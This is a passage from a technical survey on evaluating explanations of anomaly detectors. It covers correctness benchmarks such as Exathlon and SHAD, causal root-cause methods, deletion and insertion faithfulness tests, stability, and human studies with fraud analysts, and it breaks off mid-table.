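*Exathlon* (2020) was an early attempt at a public benchmark for explaining anomalies in time series. The researchers ran ten data-processing programs on a cluster of four computers over two and a half months. They disturbed some of the runs, for example by flooding a program with input, cutting off its input, overloading the processors or killing processes. This produced 93 recordings of 2,283 measurements each, with 97 injected anomalies.

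The labels give the time of each fault and how long its effects lasted. They don't show which measurements the fault affected, so the benchmark can't test correctness in the sense used here. The researchers chose four other criteria, partly because experts can't always supply a list of the right features in complex systems:

- **Conciseness** is the number of features in the explanation.
- **Consistency** is how far explanations of similar anomalies name the same features. The researchers compute the entropy H of the named features, which is 0 if every explanation names the same single feature and 1 if every explanation names the same two. Since longer explanations have higher entropy, they also report 2^H divided by the average length, which is 1 if the explanations are identical.
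- **Accuracy** is how well the explanation works as a detection rule on other data.
- **Efficiency** is the time needed to produce the explanation.

An explanation can be accurate in this sense without naming the right cause. When a program's input stalls, the rule "processor time is low" could identify the anomaly perfectly, even though the processor is idle because the input stopped.

The researchers compared three explainers on a reduced set of 19 features. MacroBase and EXstream look for rules that separate the anomaly from the normal data just before it, while LIME queries the detector. LIME returns weights instead of a rule, so it has no accuracy score. Precision is the share of data points flagged by the rule that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous points that the rule flags.

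| | MacroBase | EXstream | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per explanation | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Inconsistency within one anomaly (1 is best) | 1.39 | 1.42 | 2.60 |
| Precision / recall, same anomaly | 76% / 75% | 68% / 53% | – |
| Precision / recall, other anomalies of the same type | 58% / 59% | 61% / 32% | – |
| Seconds per explanation | 2.0 | 0.01 | 245 |

The rules worked less well on other anomalies of the same type because they contained fixed thresholds. For one stalled input, EXstream's rule required a feature related to the number of processed records to be at or below −3.42. For another, the threshold for the same feature was −0.23. The stricter rule misses any stall in which the feature stays above −3.42, even though it uses a sensible feature.

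MacroBase and EXstream also selected different features to explain the same stalled inputs. *Exathlon* notes that both may be right, since processed records, received records and processor time are correlated and all make sense as signs of a stall. Nobody can score the two explanations for correctness without ground-truth labels for the features.

### Fraud cases and wire mesh

Tritscher and colleagues tried different references for SHAP on simulated accounts and photographs of wire mesh, and they did have such keys for both. The accounts come from *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues, 2022), for which people played a business game in the kind of software that companies use to run their operations. The team designed the fraud scenarios with auditing experts, and the data include labels for the features that experts consider signs of each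 fraud. The 57 photographs of faulty mesh come from MVTec, a public collection of industrial images in which people have outlined the defects.

To keep a weak detector's mistakes from counting against the explainers, Tritscher and colleagues used the run of the game and the type of product on which their detectors did best. For the accounts, they chose the second most accurate detector, an autoencoder, because the most accurate one made erratic decisions. These choices make the comparison fairer to the explainers, but the explainers may score lower with ordinary detectors.

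The table gives average scores, in per cent, with default settings. "Gradient" is the sensitivity of the anomaly score to each feature, and "gradient × input" multiplies it by the feature's value. Layerwise relevance propagation passes the score back through a neural network one layer at a time.

| Method | Fraud, ROC | Fraud, cosine | Mesh, ROC | Mesh, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.7 | −28.7 | 50.2 | 6.3 |
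| LIME | 75.7 | 28.6 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| SHAP | 74.4 | 32.3 | 64.5 | −5.3 |
| Gradient | 50.4 | 6.0 | 72.4 | 22.1 |
| Gradient × input | 88.1 | 63.7 | 76.5 | 25.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8 | 35.6 | 64.1 | 13.5 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 65.3 | −22.0 | 65.0 | 1.8 |

Gradient × input, one of the simplest methods, came first on both data sets. SHAP, the most popular, scored about the same as LIME on the fraud cases, slightly lower by ROC area and slightly higher by cosine similarity. On the mesh, SHAP scored higher than LIME by ROC area and lower by cosine similarity, so the order of two methods can depend on the measure.

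Random noise should have a ROC area of about 50%, as it does on the mesh. On the fraud data it has 22.7%, which Tritscher and colleagues don't explain. Something about those data or the scoring must favour normal features, so a method that scores 50% there may be better than it seems.

The settings mattered about as much as the method. Changing one assumption about the autoencoder in layerwise relevance propagation raised its ROC area on the fraud cases from 65.3% to 88.0%, though the shares no longer added up to the anomaly score. Integrated gradients improved when its reference was a nearby record with the lowest possible score, and its ROC area rose to 90.8% on the fraud cases and 96.2% on the mesh, the best results in the study.

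The second of those figures needs some caution, because the search for a reference had again exploited a weakness in the detector and left the bent wires in place. A comparison with such a reference is hard to interpret, even if it highlights the right area.

A heat map can also be poor despite a ROC area of 96%. Suppose 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels are defective. If 396 normal pixels have the largest shares and the defective ones come next, the 396 brightest pixels all lie outside the defect, but the ROC area is still 1 − 396/9,900 = 96%. Tritscher and colleagues chose the measure because it gives higher scores to explanations that rank the right features near the top, but ranking them somewhat lower barely reduces the score when normal features vastly outnumber anomalous ones. The cosine similarity for the same mesh result was only 34.5%.

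### SHAD

SHAD, the cloud storage benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues, is a harder test. It contains 215 recordings of a storage system with three servers. Each recording lasts about 18 hours and has 171 measurements, taken once a minute. In 83 recordings nothing goes wrong. In the other 132, the engineers caused one of three kinds of failure:

- **Disk failures (38 recordings).** The engineers detached one or more disks from the operating system.
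- **Server failures (48).** They blocked a server's network traffic, or slowed it down gradually.
- **Node failures (46).** They killed some of the 18 programs that store and retrieve data, called storage nodes.

Stanzione and colleagues compared 18 detectors, then tested explanations for three of the best, which use different approaches. OmniAnomaly reconstructs the recording, a convolutional neural network (CNN) predicts the next values, and KMeansAD measures the distance to typical patterns. The researchers split each detector's anomaly score by measurement and used NDCG, a ranking metric, to check whether the measurements of the failed components came first.

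| Failure | Measurements in the key | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Disks at different times | 11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Servers at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gradual server failure | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
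| Nodes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Nodes at different times | 115 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

No detector beat the random order by more than 0.03 on any type of failure, and several did clearly worse. These detectors did well on the benchmark's tests, so accurate detection evidently doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. However, Stanzione and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of built-in attribution and left more refined methods, which would include Shapley values, for later work.

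The same is true of the best scores, which are for nodes that fail on several servers at once. Stanzione and colleagues give the average number of measurements affected by such a failure as 140 in their main text and 100.7 in their appendix. In a random order, each place is equally likely to hold a measurement from the key. If NDCG counts no more places than there are measurements in the key, its expected value is therefore the key's share of all 171 measurements, which would be 140/171 = 0.82 or 100.7/171 = 0.59.

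The benchmark's own random score of 0.57 fits the lower number. The design fits it too, because most of these experiments affect two servers, which have 94 measurements between them. OmniAnomaly's 0.60 is therefore about what a random ordering of the list would score. If the main text's 140 were right, all three detectors would be far below chance.

#### Language models

Stanzione and colleagues also asked five language models (Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral) to name at least one affected measurement. The models received either summary statistics for every measurement, an image with a small plot of each, or a written description of that image. Across the five models, 1% to 2% of answers were correct, depending on the kind of input. Averaged over the three kinds, Grok did best, at 4.8%, and Claude worst, at 0.6%.

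This is far below chance. Across the 132 recordings with a failure, the key contains about 54 of the 171 measurements on average, so a randomly chosen measurement would be right about three times in ten. Accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points when the researchers told the models that a failure had occurred, but it was still well below chance.

The models did poorly on the other questions too. Most of them reported an anomaly in nearly every recording, including the normal ones. The best model correctly identified when the failure happened in 12% of cases. Providing the list of failed components raised the models' timing scores by 14 points on average but hardly improved their scores for judging how serious the failure was.

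Each model had to study 171 curves in a single call without tools, and might do much better if it could run its own calculations on the raw data. But a model that lacked skill would normally do about as well as chance, and these models were wrong much more often than that. The way the benchmark labels causes and effects may be part of the reason.

### One cause, many effects

A fault has one cause but may have many visible effects, and SHAD's key covers only the components that the engineers targeted. So an attribution can score badly for accurately including the other effects. The three servers have 47 measurements each, 141 in total. The other 30 measurements, such as total network traffic and the rate of customer requests, describe the whole system. Judging by the counts in the key, these 30 are never in it.

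An outsider would probably look first at system-wide measurements such as total throughput. When a server drops out, about a third of customer requests fail and total throughput falls visibly. Someone who names total throughput has described a real and important effect but gets no credit. If the language models tended to pick such measurements, that would explain why they did worse than chance, though this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

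The detectors' results on server failures also fit this account. When one server failed, KMeansAD scored 0.16 and OmniAnomaly scored 0.17, compared with 0.26 for a random order. A detector could get such low scores because it responds strongly to the two healthy servers as they take over the work, or because its attributions are bad. We can't tell which from the key.

The three detectors' scores of 0.00 on single disk failures are harder to excuse. A lost disk sets off repair work elsewhere that the answer key leaves out, but the disk's own four measurements should also change abruptly when it disappears, and an engineer would want at least one of them near the top of the list.

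The key can also include too many measurements. If one of a server's six storage nodes crashes, all 47 measurements of that server count as affected, although the other five nodes keep working and some of the 47 may hardly change. In 16 of the 46 recordings of node failures, the crash also triggered a bug in the monitoring software, which then stopped reporting other measurements of that server. The most noticeable change in such a recording may be the gap in the data caused by this bug.

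The other tests treat causes and effects differently:

| Test | What the key contains | Effects on other features |
|---|---|---|
| Planted anomalies | The altered features | Usually none, if the tester edits a finished record |
| Wire mesh | The visible defect | None in the key; whatever bent the wire isn't in the picture |
| Simulated fraud | Features that experts consider signs of the fraud | In the key if experts consider them signs |
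| *Exathlon* | The time of the fault and of its after-effects | Only their timing |
| SHAD | All measurements of the targeted components | Not in the key |

The mesh and fraud keys are therefore closer to lists of symptoms than lists of causes. This makes them suitable for testing attributions, which can only point to features in the record, but a high score on them doesn't show that a method could find the broken part in a storage system.

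SHAD could offer a fairer test without new experiments. Researchers could use its 83 normal recordings to see how much each measurement usually varies, then work out which measurements a given fault disturbed. They could then score an explanation against both the causes and the effects, to see whether a low score on the causes reflects a wrong explanation or an accurate description of the effects.

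#### Using a causal graph

Some methods try to find the cause directly. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) start from a known diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, they check whether its value is unexpected given the values of its direct causes.

Suppose a website gets an average of 100 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. Its response time is normally 2 milliseconds times the number of requests that minute, give or take 5 milliseconds in total. In one minute, it gets 160 requests and its response time is 322 milliseconds. Both values are about six standard deviations above average. But a response time of about 320 milliseconds is normal for 160 requests, so the surge in requests is the cause of the anomaly.

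Janzing and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the outlier score of one variable among the variables that influence it. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) similarly uses integrated gradients to trace the outlier to the unexplained part of each variable.

These methods can also miss the real cause. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the connection between two computers may break, which disturbs everything downstream although neither computer is at fault. In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024), a causal method had trouble finding the right variable when the fault was smaller than the ordinary noise, even though the researchers had given it the true causal diagram.

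Most users don't have the true diagram, and the answer can depend on it. If the bank's customers first choose a shop and then decide how much to spend, the flagged payment's price level is unremarkable and its amount is 2.9 standard deviations above what is expected at such a shop, so the amount is the likely cause. If they first decide how much to spend and then choose a shop, the amount is 2 standard deviations above average and the price level is 2.3 below what is expected for that amount, so the price level is slightly more suspicious. The payment data alone isn't enough to tell which order is right.

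## Faithfulness: does the explanation describe the detector?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful explanation of an anomaly therefore describes what the detector responded to, which may not be the anomaly's real cause. An explanation that correctly identifies the cause can also be unfaithful, if the detector responded to something else.

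Suppose a software update makes the bank read payment times in the wrong time zone, so the flagged payment reaches the detector with h = 4 instead of h = 1. The score rises to 9 + 16 = 25, and most of it now comes from the hour. If a thief made the payment and the real sign of fraud is the large amount at a cheap shop, "unusual hour" is the wrong reason to suspect fraud. It is still faithful to how the detector computed the score, and the bank's engineers need it because it leads them to the bug. An explainer that named the amount and the price level would correctly identify the sign of fraud but wouldn't help the engineers find the bug.

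*AnomalyJev* (2026), which grades written explanations of image anomalies, uses "faithful" in a different sense, closer to "correct". It calls an explanation faithful if it contains few incorrect details. AnomalyGPT ranked first by this measure, largely because its template sentences rarely contain details that can be checked.

Testers can measure faithfulness without knowing the real cause of an anomaly. They only need a detector they can query, so they can use real alarms as well as planted ones.

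### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test takes away the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how quickly the score falls:

1. Rank the features by their shares.
2. Replace the top feature with a reference value and run the detector again.
3. Keep that replacement, replace the next feature, and continue until every feature has its reference value.
4. Plot the score against the number of replaced features and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means a faster fall and a better ranking.
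5. Do the same with random rankings for comparison.

Replacing one feature of the bank's payment with its average, as in the first section, lowers the score from 10 to 2 for the amount, 5 for the price level or 9 for the hour. The Shapley values relative to the average payment also rank the amount first, then the price level, then the hour, so the test replaces the features in that order. The score falls from 10 to 2, then 1, then 0. Averaged over all possible orders, it falls from 10 to 5.3, then 2, then 0. If we join the points with straight lines and count each step as 1 wide, the areas under the two curves are 8 and 12.3, so the attribution beats a random ranking.

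An insertion test starts from the reference payment and restores the observed values, most important first. Here, a larger area is better. The score goes from 0 to 4, 9 and 10, which gives an area of 18, compared with 12.3 for a random order. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits both tests to a 2018 paper by Petsiuk and colleagues.

The two tests can rank explanations differently. The order "amount, hour, price level" does better than "price level, amount, hour" in the deletion test (8 against 11, where lower is better) but worse in the insertion test (14 against 15, where higher is better). Shanklin and colleagues show that three other common measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite ways. They argue that the measures test different claims. "Amount and price level" might mean that the score depends on these features, or that these features alone are enough to produce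 it. Both readings are reasonable, so the evaluator has to choose one before running a test.

Some tests use the sizes of the shares as well as their order. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, removes each of 166 input fields on its own and records how the prediction changes. The researchers then correlate these changes with the shares. For the payment, the correlation between the falls (8, 5 and 1) and the shares (6, 3 and 1) is 0.98.

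A much weaker test checks only that the shares add up to the difference between the record's score and the reference's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass trivially. An attribution that gave all 10 points to the hour would pass too.

### The reference can decide the winner

A deletion test needs reference values, as Shapley values do. If the bank uses an ordinary payment at this shop (−1, −1, 0) instead of the average payment, the results are 1 for amount, 10 for price level (which already matches the reference) and 9 for hour.

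The table gives the areas for the three Shapley attributions from the earlier section, each tested with all three references. Lower is better.

| Order of replacement | Tested with average payment | Tested with payment of this size | Tested with payment at this shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price level, hour (Shapley values relative to the average payment) | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Price level, hour, amount (relative to a payment of this size) | 14 | 6 | 24 |
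| Amount, hour, price level (relative to a payment at this shop) | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Random order, on average | 12.3 | 15 | 15 |

Each attribution comes first, or ties for first, when the test uses that attribution's own reference. All three attributions are exact, but each of the last two does worse than a random order in at least one other column.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem with image classifiers. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 explainers using over 2,000 photographs, and the explainers' ranking depended on which values replaced the deleted pixels.

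They also prove that this happens with linear models, where each feature adds its weight times its value, w × x, to the score. Setting a feature to zero removes w × x, so methods such as gradient × input, which compute that product, rank the features best. If the test adds random noise to a feature instead, the score changes in proportion to w, and the plain gradient is best. More data wouldn't settle which explainer is better, because the answer depends on which test is used.

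It is still reasonable to test an explanation with its own reference. "Large for this shop" is a claim about how the payment differs from ordinary payments at this shop, and the test in the last column checks that claim. But it is unfair to use the same test to compare explainers that use different references. Such a comparison should at least report results for several references.

### Better controls than random features

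In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ran a deletion test on an isolation forest for payment fraud with 376 features. The explainer, ExIFFI, calculates each feature's importance from the tree splits that isolate a payment. Ozechi replaced the top features with their medians from the training period and compared the change in score with the change from replacing the same number of random features. Replacing the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and the ratio for the top 20 features was 12.2.

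Those ratios are impressive, but replacing the top five features changed the score by only about 3% on average. Random features are also an easy control to beat. ExIFFI tends to select features with extreme values, whereas a random feature is often already close to its median, so replacing it barely changes the payment. Some of ExIFFI's advantage may therefore come from making a larger change to the payment.

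*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) used a stricter control. Its system represents each video as a graph of people or objects, their actions and the outcomes. The system removes part of the graph, and a generative model rebuilds the numerical features that the detector takes as input.

Removing the chains of events that led to outcomes lowered the accuracy of six detectors on surveillance footage by 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the same number of random elements altered the features about as much but changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction, so the size of the alteration can't explain the larger drop. Rebuilding alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

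The result depended on the researchers training their graph encoder to be sensitive to these chains of events. When they left out that objective, removing the chains had no more effect than removing random elements. The method also measures accuracy over a whole data set, so it can't check the explanation of a single alarm.

The same researchers tried a simpler check on Holmes-VAU, a model that describes anomalies in videos. They prompted it to ignore a person in a video of a robbery. The written explanation changed, but the anomaly score stayed nearly the same. At least in this case, the explanation did not describe what produced the score.

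### Replacing sounds with their reconstructions

The January 2026 study *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* uses the autoencoder itself to supply the replacement values. The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder and a masked one on 4,327 normal ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer. They then tested both on 3,235 other recordings, 105 of which captured broken, stuck or uneven boards.

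Six explanation methods highlighted the parts of each recording that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The researchers replaced those parts with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, ran the altered recording through the autoencoder again, and computed

faithfulness = max(1 − error after replacement / error before replacement, 0)

The linear autoencoder from the payment example rebuilds an amount of 2 and a price level of −1 as 0.5 each, with a total error of 4.5. If we replace only the amount with 0.5, the autoencoder rebuilds both features as −0.25, and the error falls to 1.125. The faithfulness score is then 1 − 1.125/4.5 = 0.75. Replacing both features with 0.5 reduces the error to 0, which gives a score of 1.

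The previous section's comparison with human marks covered 46 recordings. The researchers used the F-score, which combines the share of highlights that fall in marked stretches with the share of marked stretches that contain a highlight.

| | Ordinary autoencoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy (ROC area), main run | 0.916 | 0.902 |
| Detection accuracy, average of five runs | 0.885 | 0.864 |
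| Best agreement with human marks (F-score) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | Lower | Higher for all six methods |

The study plots the faithfulness scores only as curves, so the last row has no numbers. The F-scores are the best results from six methods and a range of thresholds on the same 46 recordings, so both are somewhat optimistic.

The masked autoencoder did best on both measures, but the best explanation method depended on the measure. A saliency map, which shows how sensitive the error is to each part of the recording, matched the human marks most closely. An error map, which shows the reconstruction error itself, was the most faithful. Integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP were also fairly faithful but located the anomalies less precisely.

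The test probably favours error maps. An error map highlights the places where a recording differs most from its reconstruction, and the test then removes those differences. This is another case where the explainer and the test use the same reference. The test may also favour the masked autoencoder, because if its errors are concentrated in fewer places, replacing a fixed share of the recording removes more of the total error.

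One version of the test also mixes faithfulness with correctness. It replaces a highlighted one-second segment only if the segment overlaps a stretch people had marked. If the autoencoder had responded to a hum elsewhere in the recording, an explanation pointing to the hum would get no credit. The other version replaces individual highlighted moments regardless of the human marks, so it better tests faithfulness.

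### Records unlike any in the training data

Like KernelSHAP, deletion tests create unrealistic records, so testers can't be sure why the score changed. The deletion may have removed information the detector relied on, or the detector may be responding to how unrealistic the altered record is.

Because such records tend to score high, an irrelevant feature can look important. For example, a payment with a = 3.5, p = 3.5 and h = 3.2 is an expensive purchase at an expensive shop at a very unusual hour. The amount fits the shop exactly, so the whole score of 10.24 comes from the hour. Replacing the hour with its average lowers the score by 10.24. But replacing the amount with its average puts an ordinary purchase in a very expensive shop, which raises the score by 12.25. Ozechi measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, which would make the amount seem more important than the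 hour.

Insertion tests on images usually start from a blank or noisy picture. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything the model had trained on, whereas deletion tests got most of their score from more realistic pictures. The insertion test ranked explainers more consistently across references, but they argue this is mainly because it rewards whatever gets the model away from the unrealistic pictures soonest. A test that starts from an ordinary payment should have less of this problem, although the partly restored payments in between can still be odd.

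A high score on such a test may still come from the wrong calculation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion tests check only a model's output, not whether the altered image produces it through the same internal pathway as the original. The paper reports that black images with no content could produce high confidence.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

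- **More realistic replacements.** A generative model can fill the gap with something plausible, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The test deletes the snow, and the generative model paints in more snow.
- **A neutral image for each model.** Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces no activity in the model's penultimate layer. It removed information with less distortion than standard replacements such as grey or noise, but every model needs its own.
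- **Retraining.** A method called ROAR retrains the model on data with the highlighted features removed, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the result describes the retrained model, and the bank wants to know about the detector that raised the alarm. *F-Fidelity* (2024) makes a smaller change by fine-tuning the existing model, and it outperformed earlier measures in the researchers' tests.
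- **Training for the test from the start.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition. An attribution counts as faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain alterations and the model has trained on alterations of that kind. A masked autoencoder comes close to meeting the second condition if testers hide parts of a recording in the same way as in training.

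Researchers can also test an explanation by altering the detector instead of the record. If they randomise the detector's weights, a faithful explanation should change. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a 2018 experiment in which some explainers produced similar heat maps for a trained model and a randomised one, possibly because they were mostly tracing the outlines of objects. This check needs no reference values and can reveal an explainer whose output doesn't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that the details of an explanation are right.

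### Stability

An explanation is stable if repeated runs on the same record give the same explanation, or if nearly identical records get nearly identical explanations. Unstable explanations may be unfaithful, because the detector usually hasn't changed between runs.

KernelSHAP's explanations can vary between runs because it samples coalitions and often uses a random set of background records. Suppose the bank draws ten normal payments at random as the background and computes the Shapley values exactly. The amount's share averages 5.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 across draws. In about 4% of draws, the price level gets a larger share than the amount. With 100 background payments, this almost never happens, but each explanation needs ten times as many detector queries.

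Explanations can also differ sharply between nearly identical records, even without random sampling. Suppose an explainer uses the nearest normal payment as its reference, choosing between the ordinary payment of this size (2, 2, 0) and the ordinary payment at this shop (−1, −1, 0). If the flagged payment's amount is 2.01, the first is nearer, so the price level gets about 9 points and the amount almost none. If the amount is 1.99, the second is nearer, and the shares are reversed.

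The 2025 study *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* tried to make explanations more consistent by choosing the background carefully. The researchers trained ten types of forecasting model on data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office. An hour counted as anomalous if its consumption was unusually far from the forecast. For each anomaly, they used the 100 most similar stretches of training data as the background, giving more weight to the features that mattered most for forecasting. They then compared the explanations with those from a random background.

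The matched background reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average. The reduction ranged from 4.2% for LIME on the shop's data to 80.3% for one version of SHAP on the factory's, and it was statistically significant in 15 of 25 combinations of building and explanation method. The choice of background also changed which features ranked highest. For one anomaly in the home, the top features were the month and other calendar features with the random background, but past consumption and the weather with the matched one.

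But the 38% doesn't measure stability in either of the senses above. The researchers calculated how much each feature's importance varied across different anomalies, not across repeated runs on the same one. Different anomalies can have different causes, so their explanations should differ. An explainer that attributed every anomaly to temperature, by the same amount, would have no variability.

The 38% reduction may also be partly due to scale. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's forecast and its average forecast for the background. A background that resembles the anomaly usually makes this difference smaller, so the SHAP values and their spread shrink too, even if the order of the features stays the same. Dividing the spread by the average size of the SHAP values would show how much of the reduction remains. Choosing the background by similarity also removes one source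 of random variation, so it probably makes the explanations more stable from run to run, but the study gives no figures for that.

Stable explanations can also become less faithful over time. Ozechi applied one isolation forest to four successive periods of payments. Feature rankings were similar in neighbouring periods (correlations of 0.81 to 0.83), but the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1% between the first period and the last. Part of this fall may not reflect a loss of faithfulness, because the top five features' share of total importance also dropped, from about 18% to 17%. If importance really is more spread out, replacing five features should have less effect.

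Updating the detector made a larger difference. Ozechi tested the original detector's explanations on newer detectors, which had also trained on later data. Replacing the features those explanations ranked highest changed the newer detectors' scores only 72% to 77% as much as replacing the features ranked highest by the newer detectors' own explanations. A bank that retrains its detector should therefore generate new explanations for any open alarms.

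## Usefulness: does the explanation help the person who reads it?

An explanation is useful if it makes an analyst's decisions more accurate, faster or less tiring. An explanation can be correct and faithful without changing her decision or how quickly she makes it. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) measured accuracy, speed and effort: the share of alerts people judged correctly, the time they took, and the mental effort they reported on a nine-point scale.

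An explanation can make a reader more confident without improving her decisions, so whether she likes it doesn't show whether it helps. A fair test compares the decisions people make using the score and an explanation with those they make using the score alone. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted patients' oxygen problems with and without a model that came with SHAP explanations. The doctors did better with the model, but the prediction alone might have helped them just as much.

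Amarasinghe and colleagues also warn against a popular substitute task in which people read an explanation and guess the model's output, which hardly anyone does in their actual job. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that success at this task didn't predict how much explanations helped with a real decision.

### Counting features with a simulated analyst

In 2015, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to measure an analyst's effort without recruiting participants. Their "sequential feature explanation" ranks a record's features. The analyst sees them one at a time, starting from the top, until she recognises the anomaly, and an explanation is better if she needs fewer features.

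The analyst in their tests is a program that estimates, from any subset of features, the probability that a record is normal. To build it, they took ordinary classification data sets, treated some classes as anomalies, and trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to distinguish anomalies from normal records. A forest needs a fixed set of inputs, so they trained a separate 500-tree forest for every subset of features up to a maximum size. The program classifies a record as an anomaly when the probability falls to a threshold. They averaged the results over thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which represent increasingly cautious analysts.

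To apply the measure to the bank's payment (a = 2, p = −1, h = 1), suppose a simple analyst initially considers fraudulent and normal payments equally likely. She expects normal payments to follow the usual bell curves, and each feature of a fraudulent payment to fall anywhere between −3 and 3 with equal probability.

| Order of features | Probability of "normal" after 1, 2 and 3 features | Features needed at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | Average |
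|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price level, hour | 24%, 6%, 8% | 1, 2, 2 | 1.7 |
| Amount, hour, price level | 24%, 32%, 8% | 1, 3, 3 | 2.3 |
| Hour, amount, price level | 59%, 32%, 8% | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend a method that would produce the order in the top row. At each step, it adds the feature that makes the values revealed so far least likely among normal records. A version that needs less computation evaluates each feature separately. It would also start with the amount, but price level and hour would tie, because values of −1 and 1 are equally common.

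They tested these two methods and two others that rank features by how much more normal the record looks without them. On more than 10,000 test sets from seven data sources, all four methods needed fewer features than a random order. The two methods based on how unlikely the revealed values are did as well as the removal methods or better. Considering combinations of features made almost no difference, probably because most of these anomalies were easy. For most of the data sources, the best possible choice needed close to one feature on average, so a single value was usually enough to reveal the anomaly, which isn't true of the bank's payment.

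On three of the seven data sources, even the best method needed clearly more features than the optimum. When the researchers replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own model, the recommended method came close to the optimum on all but one source. Much of the wasted effort therefore came from a mismatch between the detector's model of anomalies and the analyst's, which a ranking method that follows the detector cannot fix.

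The simulation generously assumes that every feature is equally hard to read and that the analyst has learned from labelled anomalies, which are scarce in most real applications. It also scores explanations only for true anomalies, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that revealing features one by one may not help an analyst clear a normal record. The bank's detector raises about 1,100 false alarms a day, so the measure would exclude most of its analysts' work. Explanations that led them to block honest customers after seeing one feature could still score very well.

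### Experiments with people who judge alerts

Weerts and colleagues tested SHAP explanations on 159 people, mostly students, who had to decide which alerts were right. The alerts came from classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

In one experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten cases in which a model had classified someone as earning more than $50,000 a year, each first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. They were right 59% of the time without explanations and 61% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than five percentage points. Reported mental effort, measured on other cases, was also practically the same, at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 9.

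The further test makes it unlikely that the null result came from too small an experiment, which is a common cause. A better objection is that the students had already answered each question once. People tend to stick to an answer they have given, which would hide some of the benefit of an explanation.

The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment, where 57 people judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results and saw each case only once. Again they found no significant effect on accuracy or effort. But the confidence interval for accuracy ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so the explanations could have substantially reduced or improved accuracy. The explanations did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw an explanation mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't.

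#### Three fraud analysts, twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had scores in the range where the retailer's model was unsure and a person normally decides. The analysts worked first with only the payment data, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation of the score too. Each explanation listed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

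Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more realistic. Jesus and colleagues had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, whereas the repeat used the actual share of 15%. The analysts could now pass a difficult case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. Two new placebo conditions used explanations made of random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

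The repeat also measured what mistakes cost, using

regret = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked honest payments) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the shop the goods, fees and possibly penalties. An honest customer whose purchase is blocked may pay another way or never return. The figure of 4 is the value of the current purchase (1) plus future purchases worth three times as much (3).

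| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | "Sure" of decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
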